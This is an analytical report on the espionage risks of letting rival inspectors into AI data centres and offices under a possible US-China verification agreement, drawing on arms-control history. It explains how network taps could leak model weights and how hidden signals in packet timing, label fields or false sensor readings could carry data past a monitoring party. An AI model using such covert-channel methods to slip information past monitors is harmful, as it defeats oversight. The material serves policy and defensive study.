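# Counterintelligence risks of admitting rival inspectors into AI facilities

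## What would rival inspectors do in an AI facility, and what could they steal?

Counterintelligence protects a state's secrets from rival spies. Arms control treaties have often made that work harder, because many oblige a state to let foreign inspectors into sites it would rather keep closed. Researchers now propose similar agreements for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as a limit on how large a system anyone may train or a duty to test a system for dangerous abilities before releasing it. If the United States and China signed such an agreement, each would want to check that the other was keeping it. The most direct way would be to send people and instruments into the buildings where AI is made and run, which would bring each country's inspectors close to some of the other's most valuable secrets.

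As of early December 2026, no agreement known to be in force gives a rival state that kind of access. The US and China have agreed to much less. In September they decided to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), do not mention inspections. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Days before Bessent's announcement, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) concluded in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that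 finding arrangements both countries could accept would still take research, testing and talks with officials and industry. The inspections described below are therefore proposals that no rivals have yet tried.

### Inside an AI facility

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. In training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists three ingredients for this: data, algorithms (the code that turns data into a model) and compute (the hardware that does the arithmetic). After the main training run, developers fine-tune the model to shape its behaviour, then use it to answer users, which is called inference. The same chips can do all of these jobs, and they look much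 the same from the outside whichever one they are doing.

The chips are in data centres, which are large, loud, heavily cooled buildings. A handful of chips share a metal case called a server, servers fill tall racks, and cables join the racks into a cluster that can work as one machine during training. Other machines store the training data and saved copies of the weights. A model has to be in the chips' memory to answer users, so every data centre that serves it to customers holds at least one complete copy. The few people who work in these halls are technicians who swap broken parts, electricians and guards.

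The developer's offices may be in a different city from its computing clusters. Researchers and engineers in those offices write the training code, plan experiments and discuss the results, and they reach the clusters over a network. The code is kept in shared company repositories, the results in internal documents and messages, and much of the know-how only in people's heads. An inspector counting chips has no reason to visit the offices, but one who wants to know how the developer trained a model may need to read the code or interview the people who wrote it. Inspections are further complicated because developers often rent their chips from a cloud company whose other customers have secrets in the same building.

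### What inspectors would have to confirm

The host is the state or company that owns the facility, and the inspecting party is the state or body that checks it. Technical papers call them the Prover and the Verifier. Under a reciprocal agreement, each government has both roles. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted for comment on an online forum, assumes that the host government colludes with all its domestic companies to break the rules undetected, and that the inspecting government and its industry are equally united in trying to steal weights, code and training data. A security service planning for a visit would probably start from a similarly harsh assumption.

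The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists what an inspecting party might want to know, including the number of chips in use, their location, the training data, and whether developers follow declared procedures. Most proposals rest on some version of four claims.

The simplest claim to check is that the host has a certain number of chips in certain places. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method that requires people on site but no new technology. The host declares its data centres and keeps a register of chips, inspectors visit to check that a random sample of the registered chips is there, and cameras then monitor whether any are removed. The alternative is a chip that proves its location by how fast it responds to signals from servers at known locations. Scher and Thiergart thought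 a secure version was at least two years away, because anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another chip respond in its place. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, still expected a determined state to get round such built-in features until much more research had been done.

However, Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to inspect every chip frequently, citing an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023. They would limit physical inspection to a full check of a data centre's hardware at the outset, a partial check after the host makes repairs or when the inspecting party demands one, and random visits for any measurement that can only be made on site.

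Proving that there are no hidden rooms or clusters is harder. Inspectors walking through a declared building can compare it with its plans and trace its cables, but they learn nothing about buildings the host never declared. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether the host has accounted for all use of its known data centres and whether it has undeclared ones, or large scattered collections of undeclared chips. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work can help answer both questions. Scher and Thiergart put more faith in tracking chips from the factory, because fewer than 20 plants make the advanced ones. If the inspecting party suspects a particular site, it may demand a visit at short notice, called a challenge inspection. Harack and colleagues warn that a state could abuse this right to enter a site that interests it for other reasons.

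Checking a limit on the size of a training run requires an account of how chips were used. Size here means the total amount of arithmetic, which depends on how many chips ran, how fast and for how long. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If a forbidden run would need 5 million, the host must account for more than 16.6 million, about 77 percent, so that too few remain to hide the run. The task is harder when developers can spread training over several sites, because five data centres with a million unexplained chip-hours each could together hide the run.

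The method chosen to verify a host's declared work determines which secrets inspectors could reach. One method is to repeat a sample of the work and see whether the results match, which requires the host's code and data and often its weights. Scher and Thiergart also describe a method that doesn't involve the code. It groups the chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links can carry a model's answers but not the heavy traffic of a large training run. Inspectors must then examine the cabling in person and keep watch over it. The forum draft proposes a more demanding system that captures evidence of every pass of data through a model, on the grounds that totals are too coarse to expose covert development or misuse.

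Finally, inspectors may want to verify the result of a safety test. They need to know that the model being tested is the one the host actually uses, and they will not want the host to see the questions beforehand. The host will not want a copy of the model to leave the facility. In principle, the test could be done without a visit, because some chips have a sealed mode that runs only code both sides have approved and releases only the result. However, the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that this mode would withstand every state-level attack. Someone would also still have to confirm in person that the hardware was genuine.

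### The secrets at stake

Model weights are the most obvious target. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and Harack and colleagues put the training cost of even a middling system at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars at least. A thief would need suitable chips to run the copy, but could also retrain it to remove its safeguards or study it for flaws to exploit in the original. A trillion weights, at one or two bytes each, take up one or two terabytes, which is far too much to memorize but fits on a drive the size of a paperback. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the cycle on which AI capabilities change at 6 to 24 months, which is a reasonable first guess at how long a stolen model would remain among the most capable.

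Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods a developer uses to build or train its models. They can be more valuable than weights, because the thief can apply them to every later model. For a country short of chips, a method that halves the computing needed for a given result is as valuable as doubling its chip supply. The core of such a method may be a single equation, or the knowledge that an approach works even though everyone else has abandoned it. An expert could leave the building with that memorized. The secret may last weeks or years, until someone else finds the method or someone who knows it publishes it or changes employer.

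Knowledge of the host's security practices is useful mainly for planning a later theft. A rival would want to know which doors the cameras miss, which staff can access the weights, what software protects the weights, and what sets off an alarm. All of this would fit in a floor plan and a few pages of notes. Some of it goes out of date quickly, because the host can change passwords within an hour and guard schedules within a week, but walls and cable routes can stay the same for the life of the building.

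Inspectors could also learn about government or military work done on the same machines. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes, and they note that a military that depends on its chips will not want a rival to know where they all are. The leak could be as small as the fact that an agency rents a certain hall, or as large as an archive of the questions its analysts asked a model. Such material keeps its value longest, because a war plan or an informant's name can stay dangerous for many years after the model that processed it is obsolete. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep military hardware away from AI sites, which is sensible but does not protect secret work done on the chips that inspectors have come to check.

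### Three ways out of the building

Information can leave with people, through instruments, or in answer to data requests.

Inspectors can look, listen, remember and talk to staff. Harack and colleagues think it "exceedingly unlikely" that an inspector relying on human senses would learn anything highly sensitive in a data centre, because the inspector would see only the building's layout, the hardware inventory and how the hardware is connected. This is surely right for model weights, which nobody can read by looking at a server. The argument is weaker for security practices, because layout and connections are much of what an intruder would want to know. It also doesn't cover interviews and office visits, where algorithmic secrets are most exposed.

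Instruments include cameras, power meters and network taps, which record the data passing between chips or servers. In the forum draft's design, a tap gives the inspecting party only short digital fingerprints of the traffic. The host keeps the traffic itself and must later submit randomly chosen pieces of it for examination in a sealed environment. A tap that works as designed reveals very little, but one that someone has altered could leak more, because it sits on a cable that may carry weights, code and customers' data.

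Data requests require the host to produce material such as activity logs, training code, test results or the model itself. This is the most valuable material that inspectors could reach, so many proposals would have the host submit it to a mutually verified data centre, a computing site that both sides have checked and guard, instead of handing it over. Each of the three routes exists because it helps to prove compliance, which is the root of what specialists call the transparency-security trade-off.

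### Who the inspectors would be

An inspector may work for the rival government or for an international body. For thirteen years under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left its gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons employs about a hundred inspectors as international civil servants.

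In a 2026 analysis for Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén and colleagues measured how often treaties used each of three types of inspector: those the parties send to each other, those of an organisation the treaty creates, and those of an organisation that already exists. Their data cover 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Two-party treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time and on an organisation's inspectors 4.9 percent. In treaties with many parties, the organisations' share rose to 47.4 percent. Their explanation is that mutual visits are manageable between two states but not across hundreds of pairings, and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politics. The data do not measure which type of inspector leaked less.

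International organisations used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other, so an international inspectorate would probably shift some of the risk from visitors to equipment. Recruiting inspectors is also difficult, because those at the nuclear and chemical agencies earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers earn $500,000 to $3 million. A developer's competitors would like to hire anyone able to judge its training code, whichever country or agency sent them.

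An international inspectorate would also take time to build. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats data centre inspections by a world AI agency as a distant goal, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency didn't have a model agreement on inspections until thirteen years after its founding. In July 2026, China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported a different kind of step towards a global AI organisation, but a new organisation can take many years to develop a working inspectorate. If Washington and Beijing wanted inspections sooner, the first inspectors would most likely come from each other's governments.

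## Why does access that proves compliance also help a spy?

A host that admits a rival's inspectors has to believe that the rival will value the agreement more than anything it could do with what they learn. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a theory of arms control around the doubt that a rival will do so. They find fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why states seldom agree to limit weapons, incomplete because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could open every site to inspection. The puzzle is why states refuse to do this when arms races cost them so much.

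### Two requirements that can conflict

Coe and Vaynman model the problem as a game between two states. The host can secretly build weapons. The inspecting party can tolerate this, offer concessions in return for restraint, or respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or building weapons of its own, each of which also burdens it. In each round the host decides whether to admit inspectors and then whether to arm. If it refuses inspectors, the inspecting party has only its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages, which detect a violation with some probability. Admitting inspectors raises that probability, but it may also reveal information that would help the inspecting party in a war or an arms race, such as how strong the host's forces are or which officials might turn against their government.

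An agreement has to meet a transparency requirement: cheating must be likely enough to come to light that it doesn't pay. For a host that stays closed, this holds when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the host's temptation to cheat. A round of secret work costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ, and *G* is what the host gains from success, compared with what it would get if the agreement collapsed. The left side is what the host risks by cheating. *S* is what both states save by avoiding arming and conflict under the agreement. The host loses its share of *S* if the work succeeds, because the finished weapon is obvious, or if the work fails but the inspecting party detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ discounts this loss slightly because it comes a round later. The agreement usually needs a higher τ when the weapon is faster to develop or more decisive,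 and admitting inspectors is one way to raise it.

The security requirement limits how much access the host can allow. The more the inspectors see, the better the inspecting state would do if it broke the agreement and attacked or outbuilt the host. The host could also leave the agreement, by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If what the two states could each expect to get by leaving adds up to more than the total they have to divide, no set of concessions will keep both in the agreement.

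Suppose a state has no reason to cheat once the chance of detection reaches 70 percent a round. If spies and satellites already provide an 80 percent chance, inspectors are unnecessary. If they provide only 30 percent, the host must open its facilities to inspectors. It can do so safely if the inspecting party would be tempted to exploit what it learned only at 85 percent or above, because any level between 70 and 85 percent deters cheating without creating that temptation. If the temptation begins at 60 percent, no level of inspection will work, even though both states would be better off with an agreement.

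In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always reach an agreement, no matter how quick or decisive the forbidden weapon was, because the host could keep granting access until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Fear of cheating therefore blocks an agreement only when the host also fears what else inspectors will learn. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the game to two states that can both arm, as the United States and China can, and the main results still hold.

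The argument assumes that inspectors would be certain to detect a violation if the host opened everything, and that an honest host would never set off an alarm. Both assumptions are less likely to hold for AI than for missiles. Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate of false alarms would change little, but a high rate would make agreement harder, because a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply.

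The theory predicts agreements without inspections where outsiders can see enough to check compliance. Where they can't, it predicts agreements with inspections if few other secrets are nearby, and no agreement otherwise. For example, plants that make the material for nuclear bombs are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Turning that material into bombs is quick work that could happen on many military bases and pass for ordinary explosives testing. A ban on building bombs would therefore require far more access to far more sensitive places.

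### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing UN inspectors, which officials in Washington took as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman, relying on a study by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Iraq was instead protecting Saddam Hussein. The office in charge of concealing weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the palaces that inspectors wanted to search were his homes. The United States was trying to bring down the regime at the time and reportedly used the inspections to help. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected to Saddam's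 security.

This is good evidence about Iraq's motives. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the trade-off, the two countries would have avoided the 2003 war. That claim is harder to accept because it assumes proof of disarmament would have satisfied a government that also wanted Saddam gone.

The years between the world wars offer a better comparison, because the same governments negotiated over different weapons. They agreed to limit large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear about any being built. Armies and air forces were harder to watch, since trained conscripts could return to uniform and factories making airliners could switch to bombers. France would accept limits on them only with inspections, and Britain refused inspections. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some British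 stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. If France had found out, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

The theory predicts this pattern, although warships were also so expensive that finance ministries had a separate reason to want limits on them. The case is relevant to AI because the secret was a weakness. A developer would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out if it were further behind than its rivals believed, or if the chips in its data centre kept failing.

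Two rounds of negotiations over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s come closest to an experiment, because the weapons and the countries stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. In the second, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access to only one production site and devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

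The effect of the new plan is hard to separate from that of Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted agreements. Coe and Vaynman judge the trade-off's severity by what officials thought of it, and officials who want a treaty may consider it less risky. Coe and Vaynman also calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This is a reason to care about the cases, but the trade-off could have caused much less spending than that.

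### Three inspections a year or seven

In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and disagreed over how many inspections to allow. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three visits a year and the United States wanted twenty. Fifteen months later the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often described anything above three as tantamount to spying, and American officials disagreed among themselves about how many visits they needed.

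In December 1962 Khrushchev again offered two or three inspection visits. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the United States would accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the inspectors' journey, provided they could confirm they had reached the right place and were free to examine it. He conceded that a suspicious tremor might come from the site of a sensitive defence installation, and could suggest only that the two sides would find some arrangement. They also disagreed about how many visits the Americans had proposed. Khrushchev believed that an American ambassador had hinted at two to four, while the ambassador remembered saying eight to ten. By 1 April 1963 the American and British proposal was down to seven visits and seven automatic seismic stations, according to an official history held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025).

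On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew the offer, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks recounts. Three weeks later the governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. This outcome fits the theory well, because the states banned the tests they could detect from outside and failed to ban those they needed visits to verify.

It is less clear why four extra visits mattered so much. Under Kennedy's safeguards, each would have been a poor opportunity for a spy, and Khrushchev had already accepted the principle of inspection. He wrote in January 1963 that inspections were unnecessary and that he had offered them purely to reach agreement. A Soviet official quoted in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* with the magazine editor Norman Cousins insisted that Khrushchev had been sure three would be enough for the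 Americans. Having made that concession at home, Khrushchev could easily have suspected bad faith when he heard that they wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, since no seismologist had derived either. This evidence suggests that the Soviets offered so few inspections because they feared spying, but that the two sides failed to agree on a number largely for political reasons.

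### Missiles, biotechnology and AI computing

A proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but in the 1970s the superpowers limited their long-range missiles without sending inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better satellites. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later gave more weight to changes in the rockets and their launch sites. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and similar launch pads for spacecraft and missiles, so a photograph might not show which was which. By the end of the decade it was putting its missiles in hardened underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites.

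Vaynman and Volpe generalize from this with two variables. Distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration, or how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, determines how much else they see while inspecting. Long-range missiles are the easiest case because they are easy to distinguish and have few uses. Civilian nuclear plants look much like military ones, but they are isolated from most other secrets, so states have been willing to let inspectors in. Where a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely used, Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail. They put five technologies in that group, and only one, modern biotechnology, is subject to a significant arms control agreement.

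That agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons but has no means of checking compliance. Its members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add some. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) records his estimate that the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant facilities, and that their number and locations kept changing. Chemical weapons were easier to check for because fewer plants make their ingredients and those plants need recognizable equipment, whereas almost any sizable biology laboratory could be used for weapons work.

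Mahley warned that inspectors might learn a plant's total capacity, which would reveal the size of its market and its likely profit, and how its equipment was arranged, which might be a trade secret. They might also learn about research on defences against biological attack. The draft allowed hosts to protect this information, but Mahley argued that inspectors could still infer some of it, and that a company that used its right to cover equipment would look as if it had something to hide.

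Mahley also said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. If so, Coe and Vaynman's assumption that a host can always open up enough to prove its honesty fails for biology, and inspections would give away secrets for very little in return. Supporters of the protocol aimed only to make a government less sure that it could hide a weapons programme. That is closer to the theory, in which detection must be good enough to deter but need not be perfect. Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the American decision a huge mistake based on illogical assessments.

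Fear of exposure was only one reason the BWC protocol talks failed. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, Iran and some other non-aligned countries rejected the continued use of export controls that limited their access to biotechnology. American officials doubted that the Senate would ratify the text. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004) argues that the talks would have reached an impasse even without the American rejection. Harack and colleagues add that the great powers could accept an unverified ban partly because they did not expect secret violations to threaten them seriously. Governments that consider AI decisive for their security will probably worry more about cheating.

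Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to be among the hardest technologies to control, because the difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in its code, and both armies and businesses will use AI for so many things. Daley is more hopeful about large computing clusters, because their bulk, power use and concentrated chip supply make them easier to watch. But anyone who inspects a cluster closely might learn how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do secret government work.

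Much of this disagreement depends on what an agreement would limit. A ban on military uses of AI would require inspectors to establish what a system was for. A limit on the size of any training run would not, because it would apply to civilian and military runs alike. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years, when states could in theory have banned all motor vehicles. Spies could have checked such a ban from outside, but states would have had to give up cars and lorries. A limit on training size has a milder version of this drawback, since it would also stop large civilian runs that might do no harm. It would simplify what inspectors have to establish, but the building they enter would still contain all its other secrets.

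### Better monitoring and the feedback loop

Vaynman (2021) points out in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that a technology that improves monitoring may improve spying just as much. This qualifies Coe and Vaynman's suggestion that improved sensing, along with neutral inspectors and more open societies, should ease the trade-off. A technology's effect depends on how much it lets a state see without the other's cooperation, how much it helps a cheater hide, and whether the inspecting party can show that it controls the information it collects.

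Daley applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring of it. The agreement would warn each side of what the other was doing but would not limit training runs. Daley argues that the familiar problems of verification would then make one another worse. The host worries about what a rival could infer from its data, so it releases less, and the inspecting party becomes less certain that the host is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which require more intrusive access, and that gives the host more to worry about.

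AI speeds up spying because software that can spot a forbidden training run can also infer sensitive details from harmless-looking records. For example, a series of reports on total chip use might reveal how often a developer runs experiments, and breakdown records might reveal how reliable its machines are. The host also has to consider what future AI systems could extract from data the inspecting party has stored.

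Daley has no measurements of this loop, and history suggests that states can escape it. In the test-ban talks, the Americans reduced their demand from twenty visits to seven although they still could not identify every tremor. In the missile talks, they dropped their demand for inspections anywhere at any time. Only the missile talks led to a treaty with inspections, but doubt about compliance did not keep pushing the Americans' demands up in either case.

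To slow the loop, Daley proposes that any monitoring system should have "filterability", meaning that its technology and the inspecting institution's procedures can both separate the answer about compliance from everything else. The host should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Inspectors' promises to ignore what they see would not be enough. Testers would have to specify an adversary, then measure what leaks when it asks many questions and combines the answers with other sources. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley considers it a conjecture that this would work against a state in AI computing, and accepts that some leakage is unavoidable.

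Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how specifically the check tests compliance, and how much the rival can already see. A check that revealed only compliance would involve no trade-off. They expect workable compromises for most of the agreements they studied, after a few years of serious preparation. They and Daley want similarly specific checks and disagree mainly about how likely they are to get them. That depends on privacy-preserving methods that nobody has yet proved against a determined state.

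The requests an inspecting party might make vary greatly in sensitivity, from a chip count at a commercial data centre to a developer's training code. For armed forces that want to keep the locations of their chips secret, Harack and colleagues suggest using monitoring hardware that reports on chips without revealing exactly where they are. The theory and the loop are both reasons to begin with requests that expose little, rather than to refuse all inspections.

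What a rival can already see is only partly reassuring, because existing knowledge can make a new fact more valuable. Harack and colleagues say that an inspection would do the host no further harm if the rival's intelligence services had already learned everything it might accidentally reveal, but real rivals know only some of it. For example, a rival might estimate a data centre's electricity use from outside, which tells it something about the centre's scale. If an agreement then supplies an exact figure for the amount of computation, the rival can divide one number by the other and estimate how efficiently the host runs its machines, which neither number would reveal alone. To decide what to release, a host would therefore need to know what its rival has already collected, which intelligence services try hard to conceal.

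## What could people, instruments and data requests carry away?

A secret leaves a facility only if a person or device can observe or copy it and then take it out. An engineer who glances at a whiteboard can remember what is written on it, but could touch a server holding the host's best model without learning anything about the weights. A network tap on that server might copy part of the weights every second but have no way to send them out. For each secret and each route, the host therefore has to assess separately whether a person or device could observe or copy the secret and whether they could take it out.

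### People

Harack and colleagues are confident that human senses would pick up little sensitive information in a data centre, partly because of precedent. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and after long negotiations about the rules, American and Soviet inspectors visited missile sites that were far more sensitive than a hall of servers. A rack of chips also reveals very little to someone walking past, whereas advanced weapons and industrial machinery can reveal a lot. Visitors would mostly see what they had come to check, but even disclosures the host had agreed to could do harm.

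An experienced engineer walking through the halls could estimate from the cooling and power equipment how many more chips the building could take. The cabling would show how many chips the host can connect for one training run, and the operator may have spent years improving the layout. A rival can already estimate some of this from satellite images, so the loss would be moderate.

Exposing the guards' routines is a more serious risk. One visit shows inspectors where the doors and cameras are, but a dozen visits at unpredictable times also show them how quickly guards respond, which checks staff skip when they are busy, and what the host changed after the last visit. Inspectors need random and short-notice visits to catch cheating, so an effective inspection plan would also let a rival observe a representative sample of the host's security. The claim about human senses therefore holds for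 weights but not for the host's defences, which any security service would consider highly sensitive.

The claim also leaves out anything an inspector brings in. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes this danger in buildings where several companies rent space. A tenant or technician with regular access could plant a device near someone else's servers or swap in an altered part, which takes less effort than a complicated hack. Short-term contractors routinely replace servers in these buildings.

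An escorted inspector on a brief visit would have fewer chances than one of those contractors. But inspections would mean more people handling the hardware, because someone has to open servers to check the chips, install the instruments and replace any that fail. A hidden device is also the main way a visitor could help steal weights.

Offices are different because the secrets there are small enough to remember. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and models, Thiergart (2025) said that algorithmic secrets are much harder to secure than weights because they can be just a couple of lines of code. Thiergart, who co-leads a group trying to make American AI developers secure against the most determined state attackers, also warned that a rival who knows a developer's methods can plan better-informed sabotage.

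Model weights may be in the offices as well as the data centre. Thiergart said in May 2025 that developers sometimes still kept them on researchers' own machines and laptops, though this was likely to become rarer. A host that prepared its data centre carefully but let inspectors walk through the research floor could therefore still expose its weights.

Interviews are riskier still, since an interviewer can ask follow-up questions. Baker and colleagues count interviews among their six main ways of checking compliance because they are simple, have precedents and need no new technology. They propose limiting the risk with a narrow set of questions agreed beforehand. Harack and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They call interviews a blunt instrument and predict that where the stakes are high, states would never agree to interviews thorough enough to be reliable.

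The risk of an interview depends on who is being interviewed. An electrician or a technician may know that forty racks left the building one night without knowing how the developer trains its models. A researcher who could confirm that a training run took place as declared would probably also know why it worked. Interviews with data-centre staff could therefore answer some questions about hidden hardware at a tolerable risk, while interviews with researchers would give a skilled questioner a chance to learn the host's best ideas.

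Any contact with staff also gives the rival's intelligence service a chance to recruit them. A recruiter wants to know who has access to the secrets, what those people are like and how to meet them without attracting attention. Baker and colleagues' plan for protecting whistleblowers would help a recruiter with all three. The host would regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspecting party secures, where the host could not listen in. The inspecting party would confirm that they were the right people by looking at their publications and social media and testing whether they knew what someone in their job should know. It might also offer money or asylum to anyone who reported a violation.

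These arrangements make sense for whistleblowers, who need privacy and protection from their own government, but someone selling secrets needs the same things. Baker and colleagues would let employees pass on only a little information and would tell the host which questions were permitted, so that staff could report an interviewer who pressed them for trade secrets. That would expose a clumsy approach, but an employee who had accepted an offer would not report it.

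Staff names alone would be less useful to a rival intelligence service than they might seem, because developers already publish many of them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's credits for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Inspections would add people's current roles, first impressions of them and a legitimate excuse to meet them privately.

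The problem of memory is worst with people who examine a developer's documents or code for the inspecting party. Harack and colleagues doubt that such an assessor could learn much from looking at a huge dataset or a finished model, beyond what software had already found. Human judgement would help more with short documents, such as a plan for how a model will answer users, but those are also the easiest to remember. A host can verify that a computer's memory has been wiped, but not that a person has forgotten what they read. Harack and colleagues suggest banning assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years afterwards. In extreme cases, assessors might have to live and work in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues admit would usually be unworkable.

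### Instruments

Unlike an inspector, an instrument may stay beside the host's chips for years. Baker and colleagues estimate that accounting precisely for how chips were used might require a sensor or tap for every chip in every data centre, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. They warn that without strong precautions, the makers could build in hidden functions for espionage or sabotage.

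Network taps would have access to the most valuable material. At the speeds Baker and colleagues consider, the data crossing a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. A tap could store only a small sample of this data, but the sample might include pieces of the weights. A tap is also of little use if the traffic is encrypted and the inspecting party's equipment has no key. The host may therefore have to share keys with that equipment or leave some traffic unencrypted, which would weaken its defences even if the tap did only what it was designed to do.

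An altered tap would still have to get its data out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to hide a message in ordinary network traffic. A sender can vary the timing of data packets, put information into parts of a packet's label that normally hold arbitrary numbers, or falsify readings that nobody else can check, such as a chip's temperature or fan speed. The paper is mainly concerned that a host might use these methods to sneak the results of forbidden work past the inspecting party, but a dishonest instrument could also use them to send the host's secrets to that party. The proposed device would therefore adjust the timing of its own reports to the inspecting party and give the host a copy of their full contents.

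They also avoided relying on any chip that both sides would have to trust. A survey they cite found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Someone could tamper with the circuit design, make tiny changes to the silicon or substitute a different chip inside the package, and a software update could not fix any of these.

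Sabotage requires a way to send signals into the facility. Most taps would only need to read data, but Baker and colleagues mention a version that could also write to the host's machines. It would fill their memory with known data and then read it back to show that nothing else was stored there. The same connection might let an attacker corrupt or slow a training run. If the inspecting party could also contact thousands of devices at once, it could disrupt a whole cluster during a crisis. This is one reason Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the devices off the internet.

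Cameras are simpler, but they record more than the inspecting party needs. A camera positioned to show that nobody has removed a chip may also show when guards change shifts, who has access to the hall and which racks break down most often. Harack and colleagues suggest monitoring a data centre for tampering with video and infrared cameras, microphones, radar and vibration sensors, and argue that this would not affect the host's security at all if done correctly, which is too optimistic. Using a fixed camera with a narrow view or keeping the footage on site would reveal much less.

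#### What power and radio emissions reveal

A power meter can reveal information about a chip's computations even without a connection to the host's data. The chip's power use varies slightly with the calculation it is performing and the numbers involved, as do its heat and the faint radio waves it emits. Engineers call this unintended release of information side-channel leakage. Spies and researchers have long used it to recover encryption keys, and researchers now use it to study AI models.

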